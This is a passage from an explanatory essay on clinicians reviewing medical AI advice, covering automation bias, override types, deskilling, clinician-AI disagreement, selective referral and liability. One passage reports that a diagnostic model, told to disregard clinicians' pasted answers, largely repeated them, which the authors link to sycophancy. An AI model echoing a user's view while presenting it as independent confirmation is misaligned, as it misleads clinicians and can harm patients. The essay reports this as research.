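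The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and other models might easily detect errors of that kind. A model's own mistakes could be harder to catch, because models trained on similar text may share them. All three models would then approve the wrong answer, and the green light would give the physician even less reason to check. Hospitals should test such a signal on the software's own errors before using it.

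### Who should answer first

Another possible remedy is to have the clinician commit to an answer before seeing the software's. People tend to *anchor* on the first answer they see, so their later judgements stay close to it. In *From tool to teammate* (2026), the trial of 70 clinicians with a customised GPT, Everett, Bunning and colleagues showed 27 clinicians the AI's opinion first and had the other 43 give their own first.

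The order made little difference to the overall scores. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval ran from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), even though seeing the AI's opinion second should have better protected clinicians' independent judgement.

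The AI did very well on these cases by itself, so clinicians who anchored on its answer usually anchored on a good one. In the Lahore trials, where half of the advice was wrong in the groups that received errors, the same habit would often have led clinicians to a wrong answer. A hospital deciding whose opinion comes first should therefore consider how accurate the software is on its own patients. Putting the clinician's opinion first may make results slightly worse when the model is right and better when it is wrong, but this trial did not test whether it helps when the model is wrong.

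Clinicians who answered before reading the AI's opinion still changed their minds afterward, mostly for the better. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen clinicians in this group never asked the software a follow-up question, but all of them revised at least one answer.

The AI's second opinion was less independent than it looked. Clinicians in the group that answered first pasted their own answers into the software along with the case, and the software had instructions to disregard those answers. Everett and colleagues later examined a sample of 58 cases and found that all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. They link this difference to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

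A clinician who gives the AI her opinion before it answers might easily take its agreement as confirmation, when it has partly repeated what she told it. A fairly simple remedy is available: the software could record its answer before it receives hers and show it only after she has committed to her own. The two opinions would then be independent, and a disagreement would be more informative.

### Dismissing good advice

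Clinicians' willingness to accept a well-written diagnosis is consistent with how they treat alerts, because in both cases they take the quick option. In the thyroid case, that meant accepting the diagnosis. With a medication alert, such as a warning about a drug interaction, it means dismissing the alert, which interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to do. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts.

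Clinicians who see frequent false alarms get into the habit of dismissing alerts. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospitalisations in which only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, so a doctor would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. If she learned to ignore the alerts, she would usually be right, but she would also miss patients the model had correctly flagged. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so responding to every alert would not have been enough to find them all.

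A high override rate therefore doesn't show whether clinicians are ignoring good advice or bad advice. To find out, somebody has to review the overrides, as the expert panel did in Nairobi.

Physicians may also dismiss good advice that they asked for. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts, anchored on their own first ideas or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted them. But the trial did not measure any of these behaviors, and if poor prompts were the cause, the problem would be how physicians used the software, which better design could solve.

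Singh and colleagues argue that software should learn from overrides. They divide them into five types by cause:

| Type of override | Why the clinician overrides | What the system should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something about the patient that the system does not | Which information to collect |
| Judgement | She has the same information and disagrees | To value the recommendation differently |
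| Workflow | She agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing about the recommendation |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The local rule |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | That she may need support |

The main example is a patient with heart failure who should start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts the model's recommendation. A newly trained nurse practitioner agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug on his own, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another new clinician accepts it because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. A simple system would count two votes for the drug and one against, although only the internist's decision is strong evidence of whether the recommendation was good.

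To correct for this, the proposal gives each clinician a capability score, *κ*, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. It then models the chance that she prefers her alternative to the recommendation as

P(prefers alternative) = σ(*β* × [value of alternative − value of recommendation]), where *β* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the alternative is better by one unit. If *β* is 3, the clinician prefers it about 95% of the time, so her override is strong evidence. If *β* is 0.2, she prefers it only about 55% of the time, so the system should learn almost nothing from her choice. Without this weighting, a system might stop recommending a good drug because many clinicians lack the confidence to prescribe it. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*.

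The taxonomy is useful even for a hospital that never trains a model, because each type of override calls for a different response. The learning system is harder to accept. Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so the software has to infer the cause from patterns of behaviour. It would also have to estimate each clinician's ability and weight her overrides accordingly. If it underrates a good clinician, it will discount the overrides that could have corrected it. Patients' later outcomes could expose such a mistake, but they take time to appear and depend on many other things.

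The value of an action in this model also depends on how the clinic gets paid, so the best recommendation for a patient could change with the contract. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, developed the framework during a live deployment under contracts that pay for outcomes. They have not yet reported a test of its predictions.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs to be able to judge a case without the software. If she relies on it for years, she may lose that ability and become worse at catching its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen.

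Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

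This was an observational study without random assignment of patients or periods. Once AI was available, the patients who had a colonoscopy without it may have differed from earlier patients in ways the analysis did not capture. The season or other changes at the centres could also have contributed. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but one comparison of two three-month periods can't establish that AI caused it.

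A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

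| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced endoscopists did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI, but the confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easy to miss and might be the first missed if attention slipped.

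The two studies may both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once clinicians stop using AI. That is only partly comforting, since a hospital that adopts AI normally intends to keep it, and its clinicians would go on using it as the Polish endoscopists did. However, a study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline in unaided detection over three years after AI was introduced, although the endoscopists' growing experience could have masked one.

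The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weak and mixed. It also concerns finding polyps, and nobody knows whether it applies to judging a written diagnosis. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test clinicians' performance without AI. This seems sensible even if the Polish result is a fluke, because without such tests a hospital would have no way to notice a decline.

### Is this a job for individual clinicians?

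Better cues and a better order of work might improve clinicians' reviews, but some critics think that hospitals and regulators ask too much of clinicians. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They say this review rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex software while caring for patients.

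W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, distinguishes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) between making sure that an AI system works at all, that it works in a particular hospital, and that it works for the patient in the room. Regulators can do much of the first and hospitals much of the second, but in practice much of the work on all three falls to the individual clinician. Price calls this a "hefty burden" and says a growing body of research shows that clinicians are poorly prepared for it.

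According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, The Regulatory Review's summary of his article, Price thinks most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to catch a model's errors. Medical schools can teach more about AI, but he expects automation bias to persist in high-pressure work. The Lahore results fit this prediction, since trained physicians with more than ten minutes per case still made mistakes.

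A reviewer who sees one patient at a time also cannot detect some defects. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor using the sepsis model could notice that many of its alerts were false, but she could not know that it missed two-thirds of cases, because a missed case produces no alert. Sánchez describes a program that chose patients for extra care and used past medical spending to measure how ill they were. US health care spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, so the program underrated Black patients' needs. Each patient's score would have looked reasonable, and researchers found the problem only by comparing tens of thousands of patients.

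While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give them a clear and limited role, with training and continuing support. In the longer run, he wants the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI, a medical AI standards group, to test systems that must work with little clinical oversight. Experts would then check random samples of the systems' output. He argues that such systems could also bring medical expertise to places with few specialists.

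The main objection to central checks is that the people doing them cannot see the individual patient. Njeri heard a murmur that her software could not have detected, and Price accepts that the clinician in the room presumably knows the patient and the local setting. Random checks also find harms only after they have happened. If a system harms one patient in 100, an expert who examines 100 random cases has about a 63% chance of finding at least one harm.

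This reply is right about individual patients, but it supports a narrower job than the one clinicians have now. It justifies asking the doctor whether the software has the facts about her patient right and whether anything is missing, which she can answer from her own knowledge. But she could hardly learn from her own cases that the software fails on a certain scanner or underrates a certain group, so the reply doesn't justify making her responsible for discovering such faults. An odd recommendation may still be the first sign of a general fault, and hospitals would want her to report it.

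Hospitals that cannot afford to test software locally rely on their clinicians instead, as Price notes. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that hospitals often develop risk scores themselves, without regulation, and that the generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator has reviewed. Moving the burden away from clinicians will therefore help least in the hospitals where clinicians are most stretched, unless a regulator or shared testing body does the testing that those hospitals cannot.

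## What should happen when the model and the clinician disagree?

Even if regulators and hospitals tested every model thoroughly, doctors would sometimes disagree with one. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans with software that looks for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have become less careful, and these figures, like override rates, can't show which.

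### A small clot in a patient who bleeds easily

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a case written with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor branch of the lung's arteries.

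Doctors usually treat a pulmonary embolism with anticoagulants, because as many as 30% of patients die without treatment. But these drugs can cause serious bleeding, and some studies suggest that a clot this small may not need treatment, especially in someone who bleeds easily. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

The hospital in the case has used a program called PE-TER for more than five years. PE-TER is imaginary, since Pozzi and colleagues know of no real system that recommends treatment for an embolism. PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and is afraid of bleeding again after bad experiences with anticoagulants.

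Philosophers and ethicists have given three answers to disagreements like this one: the doctor should defer to the program, overrule it, or get another doctor's opinion.

### Deferring to the model

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, start from how doctors treat human experts. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should adopt the system's opinion, because a doctor who overrules a source she knows to be more reliable is choosing to make more errors.

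This is a good argument, but it doesn't apply to Dr Parker. Bjerring and Busch write about future systems that are more accurate than the best practitioners and have more information. PE-TER is only about as good as a clinician, and it has never seen the patient. Bjerring and Busch also cite a study of retinal scans in which software's advantage over clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes.

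Grote and Berens, whom Pozzi and colleagues also discuss, consider a doctor and an algorithm that seem equally good. The doctor is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, and the algorithm is about as confident that the patient has another. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring to the algorithm would be reasonable, especially for a novice, because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they warn that such algorithms tend to be overconfident, so the two confidence scores may not be comparable. Their suggestion gives an experienced doctor like Parker little reason to change her mind.

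The case for deference is much stronger in narrow tasks with a single right answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw the software's diagnosis and could revise their own. They initially disagreed with the software in 499 of 1,300 assessments:

| After the disagreement | Cases | Final diagnosis correct |
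|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepted the software's diagnosis | 395 | 379 (95.9%) |
| Clinician rejected it | 104 | 33 (31.7%) |

Together with the study's count of correct diagnoses that clinicians abandoned, these figures imply that the software was right in at least 76% of the disagreements and the clinician's first diagnosis was right in at most 9%. Even the professors of otology were right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the software's advice. A hospital that found similar results with its own patients would have good reason to make deferring to the software the normal rule for that task.

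Dr Parker's case is different because a treatment has no correct label to compare it with. Pozzi and colleagues object that the argument for deference treats accuracy as what matters most, when a treatment decision also depends on risks and the patient's values. They add that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs. Parker also has to explain her decision to the patient, which she can't do well if her only reason is that the program recommended it.

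### Overruling the model

Most official guidance protects the clinician's power to overrule the model. Pozzi and colleagues quote the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance says that clinicians should be able to override AI decisions. The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, says that a human being should make any final decision that affects someone's life or quality of life, if time and circumstances permit.

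The best reason for this is that Parker will have to answer for what happens. If she couldn't refuse the full dose, she would be accountable for a choice she had no power to change. Patients also seem to want doctors to have this power. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, several patients and cardiologists thought professionals should always check the AI's results and overrule them when necessary.

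Doctors can also have good reasons to overrule a recommendation that follows the guidelines. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, describes studies in which panels of specialists rejected such recommendations because of a patient's other illnesses, past drug reactions or preferences. The AI had no information about any of these. Parker may be in the same position, since she has talked to the patient and PE-TER has not.

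The guidance lets doctors overrule the model but gives no criteria for when they should. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger of overruling with the 2015 accident on the Smiler, a roller coaster at Alton Towers in England, in which five people were seriously injured after someone overrode a computerised safety system. The comparison is loose, because a system that halts a ride is more like a safety lock than an adviser, and Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that similar incidents with medical AI are poorly documented. But the worry that clinicians will reject good advice is reasonable, because the clinical officers in Nairobi often set aside advice that experts considered sound.

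Pozzi and colleagues also object that overruling seems to leave no room for compromise. For example, PE-TER's recommendation might prompt Parker to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants, which treats the clot with a lower risk of bleeding. This objection seems unfair, because a doctor who can reject a whole recommendation can also adopt part of it. The right to overrule is best understood as settling who has decision authority, and Parker can accept that she has it and still not know which treatment to choose.

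### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose bringing in a second physician when a physician disagrees with an AI system. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons, and either may persuade the other. Parker can't do this with the AI system PE-TER. She can't learn the reasons for its recommendation, and giving it her own reasons won't change its output. She can therefore neither confirm the recommendation nor explain properly what is wrong with it.

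Kempt and Nagel wrote a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis. A doctor may proceed if the AI confirms her diagnosis, but if it contradicts her, another physician has to give an opinion. Pozzi and colleagues think the rule can extend to treatment.

To explain why Parker shouldn't simply adopt the AI's answer, Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees with her, then dies in an accident before they can discuss the case. Kempt and Nagel argue that the doctor may not just take over the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems right, but she would be foolish to ignore the diagnosis. The sensible response is to review the case with somebody who can discuss it, as the rule requires.

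The rule is also fairly close to what doctors say they would do anyway. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* asked cardiologists how they would respond if software contradicted their judgement about coronary artery disease. They most often said they would order more tests, and many would ask a colleague.

Having a second doctor review disagreements need not take much of that doctor's time. Suppose the embolism software in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study flags 10 of every 100 scans. At the agreement rates they report, radiologists would disagree with the software on 1.6 of those 10 and 2.7 of the other 90, so a second radiologist would need to look at about four scans in 100. In more than half of these, the first radiologist would have seen a clot that the software did not flag.

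Pozzi and colleagues make two objections that apply to Parker. Treatment for an embolism works only if it is prompt, so waiting for another doctor could harm the patient. The second doctor might also recommend a different treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, leaving Parker with three opinions to choose from. The objection about delay is serious, but the other is weaker. The second doctor can explain the reasons for a third opinion, which Parker can then examine, and the disagreement may show her that the case is more uncertain than she thought.

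Jongsma and Sand's *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, argues that the burden of proof should be symmetrical. A doctor who agrees with the AI also needs to justify her decision, because she and the AI may have reached the same wrong answer for different reasons. The rule of disagreement would never bring in a second doctor in these cases.

Agreement between a doctor and a program is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 82% of cases, and only about 1.2% of those shared answers will be wrong. If the doctor copies the program, they will always agree and will be wrong in 10% of cases. Kempt and Nagel recognise this danger in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, and one of their solutions is to have the doctor answer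 first. If the program then answers without access to her diagnosis, agreement is useful evidence, though both could still make the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same misleading test.

### What kind of disagreement is it?

Pozzi and colleagues think that all three positions try to settle disagreements too quickly by deciding whether the human or the AI is the authority. On one philosophical definition, an authority's opinion gives you a reason to disregard your other evidence. They argue that neither Parker nor PE-TER deserves this status. Parker should treat the recommendation as one more piece of evidence, and before deciding how to act on it, she should find out whether the disagreement is about the facts, how to weigh the risks, or what is valuable to the patient.

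Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 100 patients like this one would suffer the following harms:

| | Dangerous clots | Major bleeds | Total if equally bad | Total if a clot is twice as bad | Total if a bleed is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-dose anticoagulants | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Close monitoring | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

If clots and bleeds are equally bad, monitoring is slightly better, as Parker thinks.

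The program and the clinician may disagree because they are working from different facts. PE-TER may not have counted the patient's earlier bleeding. It might then predict only three major bleeds with the drug and one with monitoring, which would bring the totals to four and five and make the drug look better. Something like this may have happened in the case itself. Pozzi and colleagues write that the program compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, and who did best on a full dose. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding doesn't belong in that group. If this is the source of the disagreement, Parker should correct the information and run the program again. She could also repeat a test or order a new one. Checking what information the program used would be better than holding a vote among doctors.

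Parker and PE-TER could agree on every number in the first two columns and still disagree about treatment because they weigh the risks differently. If PE-TER treats a dangerous clot as twice as bad as a major bleed, the drug comes out ahead, by eight to ten. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both would then be acting cautiously, but about different dangers. More data on this patient would not help much, but another experienced doctor might, because she could say whether Parker's weighting is reasonable or whether a recent bad case has made Parker too afraid of bleeding.

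The better choice depends on what the patient wants. If the patient considers a major bleed twice as bad as a clot, monitoring would be much better, by eight to 13. A more accurate program would not change this. Even Bjerring and Busch, who defend a duty to follow superior systems, accept that a doctor and patient may look for another treatment if the recommended one conflicts with the patient's central values.

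Asking the patient has limits, though. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients can't reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and an AI system when they aren't equipped to assess either. Parker should therefore ask which outcome the patient fears more, not whether PE-TER is right. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open whether doctors should tell patients about such a disagreement at all. Telling the patient seems right in this case because the two recommendations carry such different risks. Parker must in any case explain that there is a clot, even if she gives no drug for it, since she and the program agree that it is there.

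This approach is better than applying any of the three positions to every case, but Parker may not be able to tell what kind of disagreement she has, because PE-TER doesn't show how much weight it gave to each factor. Pozzi and colleagues accept that this gets harder as a program uses more types of information. A partial remedy is to change an input and see whether the recommendation changes. If Parker deletes the history of bleeding and the recommendation stays the same, the program probably gave that history little weight. Kempt and Nagel warn against adjusting a system until it produces the answer the doctor already wanted, so she should change inputs only to understand the disagreement.

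Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not have a standard protocol for all disagreements. They are right that no single rule could cover both a disagreement over a missing fact and one over a patient's fear of bleeding. But a tired doctor at three in the morning may not have time to analyse the disagreement, and a hospital can at least decide beforehand which cases need a second person and who that person should be.

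### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast screening has long had a procedure for disagreements between radiologists. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, a third radiologist or a group of them decides, a step called *arbitration*. Kempt and Nagel mention Germany's automatic second opinion in breast screening, and attribute it to the wide variation between doctors and the harm either kind of mistake can do. A missed cancer delays treatment, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

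Arbitration works well here because nobody has to decide during a dispute whose opinion counts for more. The drawback is that the second radiologist spends most of her time confirming normal results, because most women who attend screening don't have cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard double reading of their mammograms or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. The software could not clear or recall a woman by itself.

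The trial team, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, found that this reduced the number of readings by 44%. Screening also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 with standard reading, with almost no increase in false alarms. But some of the additional cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening. These include the cancers that screening missed.

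The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was worse than double reading by more than a preset margin, and found that it was not. The difference in interval cancers was too small to establish that AI was better. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show whether the extra cancers came from sending the right images to two readers or from pointing radiologists to the right spot. It used one product in one country, so other hospitals might get different results.

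Even so, this is strong evidence that a hospital can safely give some cases less human attention if it gives the riskier ones more. This rule is easier to apply to mammograms than to patients like Parker's, because every woman in the programme has the same test and the radiologists choose between only a few decisions.

### When is a review worth its cost?

*Selective referral* makes the same idea more general. An AI system handles a case by itself unless a person's review is likely to do enough good to justify its cost. Let *e*ₘ be the model's error rate in cases of a certain type, *e*꜀ the clinician's error rate in the same cases, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, and *r* the cost of a review. The hospital should refer the case to a clinician when

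*L* × *e*ₘ > *L* × *e*꜀ + *r*

The left side is the expected loss if the model decides. The right side is the expected loss if the clinician decides, plus the cost of her time.

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 2. If the model errs in 8% of these cases and the clinician in 5%, the expected loss is 8 without a review and 7 with one, so the hospital should refer them to the clinician. If the model errs in only 6%, the expected loss without a review falls to 6, and referral is not worthwhile even though the clinician is still more accurate.

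Dividing both sides by *L* shows that the gap between the two error rates must be larger than *r*/*L*, which is two percentage points in this example. If the loss from a wrong answer were 1,000 instead of 100, a gap of 0.2 points would be enough, and the hospital should refer the cases with a 6% error rate as well. But if the clinician makes more errors than the model, referral makes things worse, no matter how little her time costs or how serious the mistakes are.

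A hospital that uses this rule needs accurate error rates for the particular type of case, because a model such as Decision2Care is far less accurate on some cases than on others. If the clinician will see the model's answer, *e*꜀ should be her error rate after seeing it, since automation bias may make it worse than her usual rate. If the rule applies only when she and the model disagree, the hospital needs to know how often each is right in those disagreements. In the ear study, letting the same clinician settle disagreements based only on her first impression would have led to very poor decisions.

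Reliable error rates also require many cases. To distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 5%, a hospital would need roughly 1,000 cases handled by the model and 1,000 by clinicians. A breast-screening programme can collect these quickly. An emergency department will probably never see enough 75-year-olds with a small clot, kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so Parker's hospital would have to group them with less similar patients or rely on judgement.

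The rule also assumes the hospital already knows how serious an error would be. But that may depend on which harm the patient fears more, as the numbers for Parker's patient showed. Selective referral therefore suits disagreements about facts better than those about values.

### Who decides while everyone waits?

A second opinion takes time, and waiting can cause harm. The formula can include this harm in the total for a review. In the example with error rates of 8% and 5%, a review was worthwhile in a clinic. If the delay adds another 2 units of expected harm in an emergency, the total with a review rises from 7 to 9, which is more than the 8 without one, so the review is no longer worthwhile.

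However, the formula treats each decision as final, and many medical decisions are not. Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a serious heart condition or a less urgent stomach or bowel problem. The doctor suspects a stomach or bowel problem and wants to send the patient home with a follow-up appointment. The AI system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. If the hospital admits the patient and the doctor was right, the patient spends an unnecessary night in a bed that the hospital could have used for someone else. If the doctor sends the patient home and the AI was right, the patient could die before the appointment.

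The doctor can keep the patient for a few hours and order more heart tests without believing the AI. This keeps both options open while a colleague reviews the case. In the meantime, it makes sense to choose the step that is easiest to undo, even if the doctor wouldn't choose it as a final decision.

This is harder to apply to Parker's patient, because a major bleed and a growing clot can both cause permanent harm. The patient is stable and the clot is small, so waiting an hour or two under close monitoring in hospital seems reasonable. Parker also prefers this option, so she should be careful not to let a temporary measure become the final decision because nobody revisits it. The hospital could set a time limit for the second opinion and list the signs, such as falling oxygen levels, that would require her to act sooner.

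Parker should have the authority to decide until the second opinion arrives. Kempt and Nagel leave the final diagnosis with the physician in charge even after a second opinion, and it would be odd for her to have less authority before it. PE-TER can't re-examine the patient if something changes, and the second doctor isn't there yet. If no second doctor is available, Parker has to decide alone. Kempt and Nagel accept that where there are no doctors, the need for some medical care can outweigh their concerns about responsibility.

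Choosing the safer step while waiting also has a drawback. If every cautious alert keeps a patient in hospital, the beds will fill with people who could have gone home, and someone more seriously ill may have to wait. Pozzi and Jongsma mention bed availability among the factors that affect real decisions. A hospital should therefore track how often these temporary admissions are necessary, and change the alert threshold if almost none are.

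Whatever Parker decides, she should write down why. Sánchez endorses a recommendation that clinicians record their reasons for accepting or rejecting AI advice, and that they give more reason than that the system recommended it. If Parker noted that the patient has bled before, fears another bleed and is stable for now, the next doctor would know what she based her decision on. If the patient's breathing got worse an hour later, that doctor would know that one of those reasons no longer held.

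## Who is liable when following or rejecting AI advice harms a patient?

Dr Parker's note would also matter if the patient later sued. A court would ask whether her decision was reasonable when she made it, and the note might be the best evidence of what she knew then. The patient could bring two kinds of claim. A *negligence* claim alleges that somebody was careless. A *product liability* claim alleges that a product was defective, and it can usually succeed without proof that the maker was careless. Clinicians and hospitals mostly face negligence claims, while software companies mostly face product liability claims.

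### What the patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Doctors owe their patients this duty, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

English courts judge breach of duty by what competent doctors do. Under *Bolam*, a 1957 case about electroconvulsive therapy, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts her practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) requires that opinion to have a logical basis. Amelie Berz, who explains both cases in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, stresses that a doctor is not liable for a wrong choice unless it was unreasonable. Parker would probably have a good defence, because the guidelines leave the choice to her. PE-TER's disagreement would not by itself put her in breach.

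Causation is often harder to prove. *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a report by Medical Protection, a British organisation that supports doctors facing claims, describes a hypothetical 64-year-old man with a persistent cough. Software screens his chest X-ray and highlights nothing. The radiologist, Dr A, is reassured by this and reports no significant abnormality. Six months later the man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within a few months. A second look at the first X-ray reveals an abnormality that should have led to more tests.

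His family must show that missing the abnormality probably made a difference. Suppose an earlier diagnosis would have saved only 30% of patients like him. In England a claim for his death would normally fail, however careless the reading, because he would probably have died anyway. The family might still recover damages for pain that earlier treatment would have spared him.

To succeed in a claim against the software company, the family would also have to show that Dr A would have found the abnormality if the software had flagged it or had not been there at all. Dr A's evidence that the software was reassuring would help the family show this, but it would also damage Dr A's own defence because it suggests that Dr A did not read the X-ray independently.

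English law makes some allowance for harms with several causes. Sometimes several parties each breach a duty and contribute to one harm, but no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Under the rule of *material contribution*, the patient then has to show only that a party's breach contributed materially. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this rule to AI, and thinks the opacity of AI is no worse a problem than others that courts already handle. This may be too optimistic, and Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce itself foresees possible "liability gaps" over causation.

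Under product liability, an injured patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless but must still prove that the product was defective, and a wrong answer is not always a defect. If a company accurately says that its software misses 5% of tumours, the software will miss some even when it works as designed. A defect is much easier to prove when a program starts missing tumours after a faulty update.

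### Four ways the decision can go

Medical Protection's other hypothetical case concerns a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, for an irregular heartbeat. She has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Software that helps set her dose recommends increasing it, and her GP follows the advice. A week later she is in intensive care after surgery for a bleed in the gut.

Here the doctor followed wrong advice, and she is the obvious person to sue because she signed the prescription. Whether she was negligent depends on why she trusted the software. Berz argues that relying on a tool endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, normally counts as reasonable practice. That defence is weaker if the doctor used the tool for a patient it was not meant for, ignored a warning in its instructions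 or overlooked signs that it was wrong. A stomach illness can change how warfarin works, so a court would ask whether a competent GP would have considered this. The practice might also be liable if it never checked the software, and so might the company if its product was defective.

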